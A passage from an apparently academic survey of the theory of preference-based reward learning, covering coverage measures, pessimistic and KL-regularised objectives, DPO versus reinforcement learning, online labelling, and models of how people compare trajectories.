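where v is a reference vector that the analyst chooses. In their example, one prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has a feature difference of (0, 1) or (0, −1), so S has a single non-zero entry, a 1 for the second feature. If v = 0, the coverage term for the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is 10 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.0001. By this measure the data hardly cover the response at all. If v = (1, 0), the difference is (0, 1) and the term is at most 1.

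The data have not changed. The first feature is the same for both responses, so its weight only adds the same constant to both rewards, and comparisons cannot determine that constant. Without a reference vector, the coverage term penalises the dataset for not determining this weight, even though the policy does not need it. Xiong and colleagues usually set the reference vector v to the average features of a reference policy's responses. Any feature that depends only on the prompt then cancels, as long as both averages use the same ρ.

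### A greedy policy that does not improve with more data

Zhu and colleagues construct a small problem in which the reward error on the compared pairs goes to zero but the greedy policy stays bad. The problem has one prompt, four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of y_1 with y_2, one comparison of y_2 with y_3, and none involving y_4, the best response.

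Only one comparison, between y_2 and y_3, gives evidence about the first weight. The reward of y_2 is 1 lower than that of y_3, so y_2 wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If y_2 wins, the evidence favours a high first weight, and maximum likelihood makes it as high as the constraints allow. The weights must sum to zero and the weight vector must have length at most 2, which allows a first weight of about 1.36. The greedy policy then picks y_1, whose true reward is 1.0 below the best.

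The other n − 1 comparisons cannot correct this, because y_1 and y_2 have the same first feature. For large n the expected loss is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues state that it exceeds 0.1 for every n above 1, though their written proof covers only n above 500. The greedy policy still fails with smaller samples, since the argument breaks down only if y_1 wins nearly all its comparisons with y_2.

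Their remedy is pessimism. Let f be the bound from the lemma, and let u(π) = E[φ(x, π(x))] − v. The pessimistic learner considers all weights within distance f of θ̂, gives each policy the lowest value that any of them allows, and picks the policy for which this value is highest:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · u(π) − f ‖u(π)‖_((S+λI)⁻¹)

The table shows the result for n = 10,000 when y_2 has won its comparison with y_3. Here v = 0, which is the feature vector of y_3, and f = 0.03 is an illustrative value.

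| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| y_2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| y_3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The penalty on y_1 and y_2 does not shrink as n grows. Only one of the n comparisons involves the first feature, so their coverage term is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in f. The coverage term of y_4 is √(n/(n − 1)), which is almost 1. No comparison includes y_4, but it differs from y_3 by exactly the feature that separates y_1 from y_2, and n − 1 comparisons measure that feature.

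With high probability the pessimistic value is below the true value for every policy at once, so overrating the chosen policy no longer contributes to the loss. What remains is the error on the best policy:

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2f ‖u(π⋆)‖_((S+λI)⁻¹)

In the four-response problem, this bound falls as 1/√n. In general, the data need to cover only the best policy, not every policy the learner might have chosen. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if this coverage term can be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of Λ√(d/n), so pessimism is close to optimal by this standard.

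They simulated the four-response problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. With more comparisons, the error on the compared pairs shrank, but the greedy policy did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. The simulation confirms that the effect appears at ordinary sample sizes. It does not show how often real datasets have this structure, since they built the problem to show the failure.

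Changing v does not affect the greedy policy but can change the pessimistic one. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. In their own problem that is the vector of y_2, which appears in every comparison, and it gives a bad result. Measured from y_2, the response y_1 scores 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, y_2 scores 0, and the other two score below −4, so the learner picks y_1 and loses 1.0. Pessimism protects the learner from doing worse than the reference, and y_1 is slightly better than y_2. Because v sets the baseline, it is worth checking that a paper's choice of v gives a baseline worth matching.

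### The KL-regularised objective

Exact pessimism is impractical for a language model, because nobody can search all policies and the features change during training. Zhu and colleagues point to the KL penalty of the usual pipeline as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data represent. Xiong and colleagues make the penalty part of the goal itself:

J_β(π) = E[ r⋆(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

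The optimum π_β⋆ is the closed-form policy given earlier, proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r⋆(x, y)/β). They argue that this objective suits language models better than pure reward, because a policy that maximises only reward gives one fixed response to each prompt. For example, a model that maximised a safety reward might refuse every request.

Substituting the closed form into the objective gives an exact expression for the loss of any policy:

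J_β(π_β⋆) − J_β(π) = β KL(π ‖ π_β⋆)

In the earlier tax example with β = 2, a fitted reward gap twice the true one raises the probability of the better answer from the optimal 0.73 to 0.88. The average true reward rises from 1.46 to 1.76, but the policy loses 0.13 on the regularised objective. The greedy policy is optimal in plain reward but loses 0.63 on the regularised objective. Bounding the suboptimality in either plain reward or the regularised objective therefore does not bound it in the other.

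The two measures also converge at different rates. For small errors, the regularised loss is approximately the variance of r̂ − r⋆ under π_β⋆, divided by 2β, so halving the reward error reduces the loss by a factor of four. A method with a reported rate of 1/n for the regularised objective is therefore not necessarily better than one with a reported rate of 1/√n for plain reward. The factor 1/(2β) also makes the approximation less useful when β is small.

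For offline data, Xiong and colleagues combine the KL penalty with explicit pessimism. One version of their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the value of a whole policy. Its guarantee has the same form as that of Zhu and colleagues, with the coverage term computed from average features. The guarantee holds against any comparison policy in the class. If v is set to the reference policy's average feature vector, the coverage term for that policy is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference on the regularised objective, however poor the data are.

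Their other version subtracts a penalty from the score of each response before computing the closed-form policy:

r̂(x, y) − f ‖φ(x, y) − v‖_((S+λI)⁻¹)

This version is easier to approximate, because developers only change the reward they pass to an existing algorithm. However, its bound on the uncertainty is weaker, because the coverage term is an average of lengths instead of the length of an average. Suppose the best policy's responses are one unit more polite than v on half the prompts and one unit less polite on the other half. An error in the politeness weight cancels across the prompts, so the first version's coverage term is zero. The second version's term is positive, because it counts the difference on every prompt.

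### Low average error with a large loss

For a neural reward model, theorists often measure coverage by probability ratios instead of features. Suppose the reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε, and the trained policy never makes a response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. Then the mean absolute error on the trained policy's responses is at most √(Mε).

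This bound permits a large loss even when ε is small. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001, and this response has a true reward of −5 but a fitted reward of 5. All other responses have true and fitted rewards of 0. The root-mean-square error under the reference is then 0.1, and a test set of 5,000 pairs from the reference would contain the harmful response once on average. The greedy policy always gives this response, making it 10,000 times as likely as under the reference. The error on it is 10, which equals √(10,000 × 0.01).

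The KL penalty helps if β is large enough. In this example, the penalised policy gives the harmful response with probability 1.5% at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5 and almost 100% at β = 0.25, with the same reward model and test error in each case. Low test error is therefore not enough to call a reward model safe to optimise unless one also specifies how far the policy may move.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use such ratios to compare reinforcement learning on a fitted reward with direct preference optimization (DPO). They define two conditions:

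- **Global coverage:** the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is at most a constant for every policy π. This requires the reference to give every possible response at least a fixed minimum probability.
- **Local coverage:** the ratio is at most a constant for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference.

Global coverage holds for text only with a very large constant. If the reference gives each of 100 successive words probability one half, the whole response has probability 2^(−100), so the constant must be at least 10³⁰.

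Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough for the reinforcement learning route. If the fitted rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference is at most 2R/β. The policy's loss on the regularised objective is then at most of order M√ε, where M is the local coverage constant for that divergence. Bounding the errors on the best policy and the trained policy separately gives 2√(Mε), which is smaller than M√ε when M exceeds 4.

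The constant can still be huge. If rewards lie between −R and R, the closed-form policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^(2R/β). For R = 5, that is about 22,000 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.5. Song and colleagues point out that a small average divergence does not rule out large ratios. For example, a policy can raise one response's probability from 0.000045% to 1%, a factor of 22,000, while its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.09.

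They prove that local coverage is not enough for DPO. Suppose there are three responses, the reference produces only the first two, and β = 1. DPO defines its implied reward by the ratio of policy to reference, so errors in that reward change the total probability of the covered responses. If the implied reward is 0.1 too low for both, their probabilities add up to e^(−0.1) = 0.905 instead of 1. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, and the KL divergence is infinite because the reference never produces that response. The labels contain no information about the third response, and DPO applies its KL constraint only on the data.

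A language model gives every response some positive probability, so the divergence is never infinite in practice. Rashidinejad and Tian also object that the earlier argument relies on events whose probability approaches zero. Despite both points, the concern still applies in practice, because DPO never samples from the policy it is training and so cannot detect when probability moves to responses outside the data.

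Song and colleagues tested a remedy, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It also lowered the larger model's KL divergence from 69 to 49. These results support the diagnosis because the added term needs no new labels, but standard reinforcement learning still had a higher win rate.

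### Why staying near the reference can fail

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, but the reward's reliability depends on the data, so the penalty reflects that reliability only if the reference policy produced the data. Rashidinejad and Tian give an example of a mismatch, in which the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, while the dataset mostly contains the best response and includes one comparison with a bad response.

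If the bad response's reward is 1 lower than its rival's, it still wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, a method that only penalises departure from the reference policy gives it no extra penalty, because it is as likely as the other responses under that policy. Rashidinejad and Tian study such problems with rewards between 0 and 1, where the best response makes up more than half of the sampled responses. They prove that DPO and several variants lose more than 0.15 in reward with a probability of about 10% or more, for every dataset size of two or more comparisons.

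Conversely, if a good response is rare in the data and loses its comparison by chance, training can lower its probability even though the initial model rightly favoured it. Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems in which the initial model is already the best policy in its class and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of about 10%. Ordinary pessimism does not prevent this, because it guarantees performance only relative to policies that the data cover.

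The method treats the two failures separately. It uses a weighted objective that favours well-covered responses, and it adjusts the labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons have less and less influence. Its largest gain over DPO across several set-ups was 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. This result alone does not show how much of the gain came from better coverage rather than other effects of the new objective.

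### What "online" adds

Papers use "online" in two senses. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the online method generates new responses during training, but a fixed reward model scores them and nobody provides new labels. In other papers, people or an AI judge also label the new responses. Only new labels can correct the reward model's errors on those responses.

| Method | New responses | New labels | What the initial data must cover |
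|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | Every policy |
| Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model | Yes | No | Every policy within a KL limit |
| Explicit pessimism | Not required | No | The best policy |
| Training with repeated labelling | Yes | Yes | Enough to start improving |

Among methods that use no new labels, explicit pessimism has the weakest requirement, but Song and colleagues consider the known general algorithm for it computationally intractable. They conjecture that the KL penalty alone cannot achieve the same guarantee.

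Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why repeated labelling helps even without a special exploration strategy. They measure coverage by how much the features vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt. The coverage constant M is the smallest number for which the target policy's feature covariance is, in every direction, at most M times the sampling policy's. M can be much smaller than the largest ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

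For example, a single feature might mark a good type of response. If the reference gives such responses with probability 0.001, the feature's variance is about 0.001. If the target policy gives them half the time, the feature's variance under that policy is 0.25 and M is about 250. One round of training that raises the probability to 0.1 reduces M to 2.8. Pairs sampled from the new policy differ in this feature 18% of the time, compared with 0.2% before, so the next round of labels is far more informative.

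With Bradley–Terry labels and linear features, Kim and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to the initial policy's responses needs, in the worst case, on the order of M/ε² comparisons to estimate the weights to within ε. Here M is the worst coverage constant among policies within a fixed distance of the target. If the dataset comes from another model, that model's coverage replaces M. For DPO with fresh responses and labels in each round, they give a total on the order of M log(1/ε) comparisons, provided that each batch is large enough.

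Ignoring other constants, with M = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100 million comparisons for offline learning and 2.3 million for repeated labelling. The logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small ε, because each label is a noisy yes or no. Even perfectly chosen pairs require about 4/ε² labels to estimate one reward gap to within ε. At ε = 0.0001, that is 400 million labels, far more than the 9.2 million that the logarithmic formula gives. The result therefore describes only how quickly training overcomes poor initial coverage.

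Some coverage is necessary at the start. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 results by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, in which the initial policy almost never produces the best response. Any learner that relies on sampling from that policy then needs roughly as many samples as the coverage constant before one of them contains that response. Kim and colleagues avoid this dependence with a sampler that chooses informative pairs from their features before training and needs only two rounds. This requires knowing the features in advance.

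Repeated labelling also assumes that the new labels are right. Kim and colleagues' analysis uses an annotator who follows the true preference probabilities exactly, but in practice an AI judge often supplies the labels. They note that repeated training on one judge's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate outputs. More rounds reduce the error due to coverage but do not remove the judge's bias.

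Developers seldom have to choose between old and new data. Xiong and colleagues analyse a hybrid scheme that begins with an offline dataset and adds labelled batches. In each round the learner does the following:

1. Fit the reward to all comparisons collected so far.
2. Compute the KL-penalised policy for that reward.
3. For each new prompt, sample one response from this policy and one from a fixed reference policy.
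4. Have the pair labelled and add it to the data.

The second response is there to make the comparison informative, so it need not be good. For batches of m pairs over T rounds, they prove that the policy from at least one round has a regularised loss of at most the order of

d / (γ√m) + f′ M_off / (mT)^(1−α)

The factor f′ grows roughly as √d/γ, and M_off measures how well the offline data cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. The exponent α is about one half when the offline and new datasets are of similar size. Xiong and colleagues say that Meta's LLaMA 2 project roughly fits this case, with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. The first term has no coverage constant because the learner collects labels on its own policies. The second term accounts for the offline data, which provide information about the best policy before the learner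 has found it.

In their purely online setting, the learner should keep both its policies close to the best policy under the current reward, while making them differ enough for their comparison to be informative. Sampling both responses from the same policy keeps the learner close to that best policy but limits how informative the comparison can be. The theory does not identify which round of the hybrid scheme produced the good policy, so developers still need a validation set to choose one.

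Xiong and colleagues also emphasise that the number of comparisons needed depends on the complexity of the reward, which may be much lower than that of the policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* reaches a similar conclusion for offline data. Its bounds depend on the number of reward features for a separate reward model and on the number of policy features for DPO. This favours fitting a reward model when the reward is simpler than the policy and data are scarce. If the true reward is not linear, however, the reward-model bound contains a constant error that more data cannot remove, whereas a suitable choice of β limits the corresponding term for DPO.

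### Checking a trained policy

A developer can estimate some of these quantities after training. The first check is to sample responses from the trained policy and compute log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) for each. The average estimates the KL divergence, but the largest values deserve more attention, because a few responses can have very large ratios while the average stays low. If a model other than the reference policy produced the comparison data, a small ratio is only weak evidence that the data cover the response.

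A more direct check uses the reward model's internal state before its last layer as the feature map φ. With S computed from the training pairs, the check compares ‖φ(x, y) − v‖_((S+λI)⁻¹) for the trained policy's responses with the same quantity for responses in the dataset. Here v should come from responses to the same prompts, so that differences between prompts do not count as poor coverage. High values identify responses whose rewards depend on feature directions that the comparisons hardly measured. Low values are less conclusive, because the calculation treats the features as fixed and the reward as linear in them.

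To test whether the reward is right, which neither check does, the developer needs new labels on pairs that include the trained policy's own responses. If the reward model predicts these labels much less well than labels on the original test pairs, the policy has probably moved beyond the reward model's training data, and the developer should add the new comparisons to that data before the next round of training. Close pairs are harder to predict, so the developer should compare accuracy between new and original pairs with similar predicted reward gaps.

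## Setting up preference learning over trajectories

A robot or a game-playing program takes many actions, and each affects the states that follow, so labellers usually compare stretches of behaviour instead of single actions. A formal setting for this case must still specify the state and action, the sampling, the labels and the measure of success, but there are more ways to define each than in the one-step case.

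### Comparing short clips

The usual reference case is Christiano et al. (2017). The state was what the agent could observe (the last four frames in Atari games), and the action was the agent's next move. Labellers watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, declared a tie, or said they could not compare them. The team counted a tie as half a win for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs. The clips generally began in different states, because the method did not assume that anyone could reset the environment to a chosen state.

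The labels follow a Bradley–Terry model in which the sum of the rewards along a clip takes the place of a single reward:

P(τ0 beats τ1) = σ( R(τ0) − R(τ1) ),  where R(τ) = Σ r(s_h, a_h)

The sum has no discount factor, so a reward counts the same wherever it occurs in the clip. The team also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.05 + 0.9σ(R(τ0) − R(τ1)). This limits how much a labelling mistake can add to the loss. If the fitted gap is 10 and the labeller picks the wrong clip, the loss on that label is 10 under the plain model and 3 under the adjusted one.

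For tasks with a known score, the team hid the score from the learner and measured success by the total true reward. For new behaviours such as the backflip, people had to watch and judge the result.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 human labels each. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it did better than the agent trained on the true score, because labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. Labellers needed three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

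### The general form

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version for data collected in advance. One trajectory of H steps comes from a distribution μ0 and the other from μ1, independently. The label then follows

P(τ0 beats τ1) = F( R⋆(τ0) − R⋆(τ1) )

where F is any increasing link function. The adjusted model of Christiano and colleagues is one example, with F(z) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(z).

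R⋆ can be a return or any other score for the whole trajectory. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 1 if it visits both rooms of a flat and 0 otherwise. No reward that depends only on the current position and action adds up to this score, because a second visit to the same room adds nothing to it. The best action also depends on where the robot has already been, so Zhan and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history. One can instead include the history in the state, but this creates many more states.

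In Zhan and colleagues' version, the two trajectories need not start in the same state. Zhu and colleagues use a narrower version, in which two policies each continue from the same initial state, drawn from ρ. When H = 1, which recovers the one-step setting, Zhu and colleagues' version gives two responses to the same prompt, while Zhan and colleagues' version gives responses to two separately drawn prompts. Using the latter for language models therefore assumes that labellers can compare answers to different questions.

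The learned policy π̂ is judged by J(π_target) − J(π̂), which is how much less return it earns than a target policy. The target can be the best policy or any other that the data cover. The learner is pessimistic, as in the one-step setting, but it now considers every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, and it uses a reference distribution over trajectories instead of the reference vector v. Zhan and colleagues recommend μ1 as the reference because the learned policy is then, with high probability, at least as good as the one that produced μ1's trajectories. They acknowledge that finding the pessimistic policy is computationally hard in general.

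### What changes after the first step

The probability of a multi-step trajectory depends on the collecting policy's choices and the transitions, so both determine which states appear in the data. If reaching a state requires three consecutive turns, each of which the collecting policy takes 10% of the time, only one trajectory in 1,000 contains that state, even if the best policy always reaches it.

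When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The early clips had not shown enough of the behaviour the later policy would need. The researchers concluded that labelling should continue throughout training.

With trajectories, the learner also has to plan after fitting the reward, because an action with a low immediate reward may lead to better states. Planning requires knowledge of the transitions or further interaction with the environment. Zhan and colleagues also treat the case of unknown transitions, which they estimate from the trajectories in the dataset without needing preference labels.

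### Moving reward between steps

When labellers compare whole trajectories, the labels depend only on each trajectory's total, so many different step rewards fit them equally well. Suppose a courier first crosses a river by bridge or tunnel and then delivers a parcel carefully or carelessly. Here are two reward functions for this task:

| Step | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 2 | −3 |
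| Take the tunnel | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver carefully after the bridge | 1 | 6 |
| Deliver carelessly after the bridge | 0 | 5 |
| Deliver carefully after the tunnel | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver carelessly after the tunnel | 0 | 0 |

The alternative reward function moves 5 units of reward from the bridge crossing to the delivery that follows it. The four possible trajectories have returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0 under both functions, so both give the same preference probabilities, and no number of comparisons between complete trips can distinguish them.

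In general, one can choose any function f of the state and replace each reward by

r′ = r(s_h, a_h) + f(s_{h+1}) − f(s_h)

The added terms cancel along the trajectory except at its two ends, so the return changes by f at the final state minus f at the first. If f is zero at the final state and all compared trajectories start in the same state, no label changes. In the example, f is −5 on the far side of the bridge and 0 elsewhere. When transitions are random, the new reward may have to depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

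A planner that maximises the return finds the best trip with either function. But the alternative makes taking the bridge look like a mistake to anyone judging single steps. It may also fail if the transitions change. Suppose roadworks now send everyone who takes the bridge to the tunnel's exit. Taking the bridge and delivering carefully still has a true return of 3, but the alternative gives it −3 + 1 = −2. A planner using the alternative would therefore choose the tunnel and lose 2 in true return.

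Comparing shorter pieces reduces this freedom. If labellers compared only the two crossings, the bridge would win 88% of the time under the true rewards and 5% under the alternative. But short pieces are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames would have required significantly more labels to reach the same result.

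Comparisons between clips of equal length still can't determine a constant added to the reward of every step. The constant is harmless if all episodes last H steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that it can reverse the task if the agent's actions determine when an episode ends. With a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy goes there as fast as possible. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. Comparisons of complete episodes with different lengths would determine the constant, because it would add a different amount to each episode's total reward.

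Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem partly explains why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length. Christiano and colleagues instead did so because they wanted the labels to be the agent's only source of information about the task. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can also learn about the task from the ending.

### Comparing two actions by their future

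Labellers can also compare two actions in the same state. The immediate reward would be a poor basis for that judgement, so Zhu and colleagues assume that people judge by Q⋆(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

P(a0 beats a1 | s) = σ( Q⋆(s, a0) − Q⋆(s, a1) )

Sampling works as in the one-step setting, and the same loss and error bound apply, with Q⋆ in place of r. The labels determine Q⋆ only up to an additive constant in each state, which doesn't affect the choice of action. The greedy policy for the fitted Q⋆ requires no planning, because Q⋆ already accounts for future rewards.

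The labeller does the planning instead. A strong chess player can often tell which of two moves leads to a better position, but a beginner may prefer a move that captures a piece but loses the game. Assuming that labellers compare actions by Q⋆ is therefore much more demanding than in the one-step setting, where Q⋆ equals r because there are no later rewards.

It also makes pessimism difficult, as Zhu and colleagues explain. A pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the value of every policy it might choose, but the labels give bounds only on Q⋆, which assumes optimal play after the first action. Suppose going left leads to a state with two actions, worth 10 and 0. Then Q⋆ for going left is 10, and good data might support a lower bound of 9. A policy that goes left and then takes the worse action gets 0, so 9 is not a lower bound on its value. When the data cover all feature directions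 well, the greedy policy performs well without pessimism. Zhu and colleagues leave open the case where the data don't.

Zhan and colleagues keep the greedy policy and add an assumption about the problem, called a soft margin. For every action a, every step and every g > 0, it requires

P( 0 < Q⋆(s, π⋆(s)) − Q⋆(s, a) < g ) ≤ (g/g0)^ν

where the probability is over the states that the best policy visits, and g0 and ν are positive constants. With g0 = 1 and ν = 2, for example, an action may be worse than the best by less than 0.1 in at most 1% of those states. The greedy policy makes a mistake only where the error in the fitted values is larger than the true gap. If small gaps are rare, mistakes are rare too.

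The data then have to cover only the states that the best policy visits, with enough comparisons of the actions available there, which is an improvement over needing good coverage everywhere. However, the condition does not count exact ties, which can cause a failure. Suppose left and right are equally good first moves, and the data cover only the states that follow left. The greedy policy may go right because of noise in the labels, and it then has no information about what to do next. A reader who relies on the theorem should also require either a unique best action in each state or data on the states that follow every tied action.

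### Summed reward or regret

Both the clip model and the action model are based on assumptions about what people have in mind when they compare. Knox and colleagues dispute the assumption that people judge a clip by its summed reward. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. In the other clip, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

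They propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V⋆(s) be the expected return from state s under the best policy. The regret of a clip is

regret(τ) = Σ [ V⋆(s_h) − Q⋆(s_h, a_h) ]

and the clip with the lower regret is more likely to win, with the difference in regrets passed through the logistic function. This is a property of a clip, whereas the regret of a bandit learner adds up losses over all the rounds of learning. The two ideas are related, because a policy's suboptimality is the average regret of its complete trajectories.

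Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The first clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the second shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a preference probability of one half. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, since the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that the first clip will be preferred 98% of the time.

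When transitions are deterministic, the negative of a clip's regret equals its summed reward plus V⋆ at its end minus V⋆ at its start. Adding this difference in V⋆ is the same operation as moving reward between steps, with f = V⋆. The two models therefore agree on comparisons between complete trajectories from the same starting state, including two responses to the same prompt, so these comparisons cannot be used to determine which model is right.

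The summed-reward and regret models can disagree sharply about responses to different prompts. In the earlier example, the better tax answer had a reward of 2, the worse poem 10 and the best poem 12. The summed-reward model predicts that the worse poem almost always beats the tax answer. The regret model predicts that the tax answer wins 88% of the time, because it is the best available answer to its prompt and the worse poem is not. Cross-prompt labels can reveal the offsets between prompts only if labellers judge by reward, because the offsets cancel again if they judge by regret.

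Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many labels based on regret, covering all pairs of clips, identify a reward function with the right set of optimal policies, while labels based on summed reward may not. Suppose a safe action always gives 0, and a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the win were worth 9 instead of 11. An error-free labeller comparing summed rewards ranks the outcomes as win, safe, loss in both cases. Bradley–Terry noise removes the ambiguity in theory, but only through very rare labels. The safe outcome would beat the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were worth 9.

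An experiment tested whether the regret model or the summed-reward model better describes people's preferences. Participants learned to steer a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step cost one or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Excluding participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out labels was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual choice a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

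The regret model has a consistent but modest advantage. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. The correlation was about 0.3 in the two groups large enough to test. Policies trained on roughly 20 to 90 of the labels were near-optimal more often with the regret model, but both models led to near-optimal policies when hundreds of labels were used.

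These results support including the start and end of a clip in the model, but the task favoured the regret model in some ways. The researchers had explained the rewards to participants and let them practise, so the participants could recognise good play. Transitions were also deterministic, so the results don't show how people judge luck. A person may prefer the clip in which a lottery ticket wins, whereas the regret model counts buying the ticket as a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge a clip by its outcome or by the decisions in it, and that the instructions and interface influence which they do.

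Regret is also harder to compute, because every change to the fitted reward changes the best policy, and with it V⋆ and Q⋆. Knox and colleagues avoid solving the whole problem each time by approximating these values from a set of policies prepared in advance.

Most developers fit summed rewards even if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch. The fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage, A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. If all episodes have the same length and the fit is exact, using this function as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because a policy's expected total advantage is the negative of its suboptimality. If episodes can end early, the additive constant that the preferences don't determine may make the fitted values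 of the best actions positive and reward the agent for never finishing. The fitted function also depends on the transitions under which people made their judgements, so it may fail in a changed environment, as in the roadworks example.

### Comparisons at every visited state

The settings so far assume that showing two options to a labeller does not affect what happens next. That assumption fails for a recommendation page that displays two items, since the items can influence what the user does afterwards. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study this case. At every state it visits, the learner chooses a pair of options and observes which one wins. The next state may depend on the pair, so the pair is the action.

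There is no underlying reward, and preference probabilities may be cyclic and may change arbitrarily between episodes. An option's score in a given state is its Borda count, with all opponents weighted equally, and the loss of a pair is 1 minus the average of its two scores. The performance measure is bandit regret summed over all episodes.

Exploration causes more regret in this setting. Tsuchiya and colleagues construct a problem in which every comparison that helps to identify the best option also leads to worse states for the rest of the episode. They prove that, over many episodes, the unavoidable regret is larger by a factor of about H^(1/3) than when the compared pair does not affect the next state, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 27-step episodes, the factor is about 3.

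The Borda count also doesn't capture whether one state's options are better than another's, because its average over all options is one half in every state. A recommendation that leads the user to a page of uniformly better items therefore earns no credit. The same constant is missing in the one-step setting, but here actions affect which state comes next, so the constant can affect which policy the user would consider best.

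Another way to handle preferences without a reward is to compare policies directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), Tsuchiya and colleagues look for an equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete to be preferred, which extends the von Neumann winner to decisions over many steps.

### The settings side by side

The table lists what each setting assumes about the label and what the labels cannot determine even with unlimited data.

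| What labellers compare | Used by | What the label depends on | What stays undetermined | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses to one prompt | Zhu and colleagues | Reward of each response | A constant for each prompt | Suboptimality |
| Two clips of equal length | Christiano and colleagues | Summed reward | At least a constant per step | True return, or human judgement of the behaviour |
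| Two whole trajectories | Zhan and colleagues | Return, or another score for the whole trajectory | How the return divides between steps | Return lost against a target policy |
| Two actions in one state | Zhu and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues | Q⋆, the optimal future return | A constant for each state | Suboptimality |
| Two clips, judged by regret | Knox and colleagues | Shortfall from optimal behaviour | Any change in reward that leaves A⋆ the same | True return of the resulting policy |
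| Two options at each visited state | Tsuchiya and colleagues | Preference probability in that state | Whether one state's options are better overall than another's | Total regret over all episodes |

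## Working out how much data trajectory comparisons need

A comparison between two 20-step trajectories gives the learner one label about 40 actions. Zhan and colleagues prove that a learner can fail no matter how many such labels it has, even if the data contain every step that the best policy takes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that data containing those steps are enough. The two results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about where the compared trajectories come from.

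### Two measures of coverage

Let μ be the distribution of the trajectories in the data, and let d^π_h(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. State–action concentrability is the largest ratio over single steps:

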